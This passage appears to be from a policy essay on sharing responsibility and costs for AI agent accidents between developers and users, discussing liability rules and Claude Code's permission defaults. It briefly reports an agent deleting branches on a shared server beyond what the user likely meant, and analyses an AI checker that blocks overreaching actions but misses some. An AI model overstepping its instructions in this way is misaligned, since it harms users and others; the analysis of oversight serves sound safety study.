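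The ratings don't show who could reduce the risks at the lowest cost. Saeri and colleagues defined responsibility as a mixture of who should act, who is able to act, and who contributes to the harm. A developer could score highly because it causes a risk, even if a user could prevent a particular accident at lower cost. The experts usually rated developers' own vulnerability at 3 to 4, so they didn't think developers were safe from the consequences, but we can't turn these ratings into a share of the harm.

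A rough calculation supports giving developers much of the work of protecting users. If a million users each spend 30 seconds a day checking an agent, their time is worth about $180 million a year at $60 an hour. If the developer could provide the same protection for $20 million a year, society would save about $160 million a year. Herley made a similar point about computer security. He valued an hour from every American internet user at $2.6 billion, and complained that security experts treated users' time as free.

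However, users sometimes know things the developer can't. Anthropic gives the example of a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches", which are separate versions of a software project. The agent tried to delete branches on a shared server, although the user may have meant only those on their own computer. A developer can make an agent ask before deleting anything, but only the user can tell it which branches they meant.

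Who pays for accidents affects who tries to prevent them. American law limits a bank customer's loss from an unauthorised electronic transfer to $50 if the customer reports it within two days, even if the customer was careless. This gives customers less reason to be careful and banks more reason to block fraud. A similar rule for AI agents would make developers refund most of a user's losses. That would make sense for accidents that developers can prevent cheaply, but not for those caused by a user's vague instructions. It also wouldn't help other people the agent harms unless the refund covered their losses too.

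### Safer defaults

By default, Claude Code needs the user's approval to run commands or change files. This protects people only if they read the requests. Many experienced users turn the setting off, and others may approve requests without reading them. A default that requires too much attention can therefore protect people less than a milder one they would keep.

Anthropic's alternative is an optional mode in which a separate AI system checks risky actions and blocks those that seem to go beyond what the user wanted. In Anthropic's tests, the system blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by employees' agents and missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone too far. With so few cases, the true miss rate could easily be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The 52 cases also include only actions that an employee refused or someone flagged later, so they leave out mistakes that nobody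 noticed.

A user would have to read at least five in six requests, without making a mistake, to match a checker that catches 83% of dangerous actions. Few people are likely to do this all day. Anthropic calls the mode a big improvement for people who would otherwise turn off all permission requests, but arguably a step backwards for those who read every request carefully. It doesn't recommend the mode as a substitute for careful human review when a mistake could do serious damage.

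Automatic checks could also make human checks more worthwhile. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous and the checker's error rates hold, it will flag about five actions in every 1,000, and about one in six of those will be dangerous. If the agent asked the user only about flagged actions, reading a request in the database example would be worth about $17 to her alone, compared with 10 cents for an ordinary one, so even a selfish user would spend the 30 seconds it takes. But the actions the checker missed would go ahead unreviewed, and a flaw in the checker would affect all its users at once.

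Companies have a commercial reason to offer defaults that save customers time or protect customers' files, but less reason to offer defaults that inconvenience customers to protect other people. For example, a limit on how many emails an agent can send mainly protects the people who would have received the extra emails, and a customer who finds the limit annoying can switch to a provider without one.
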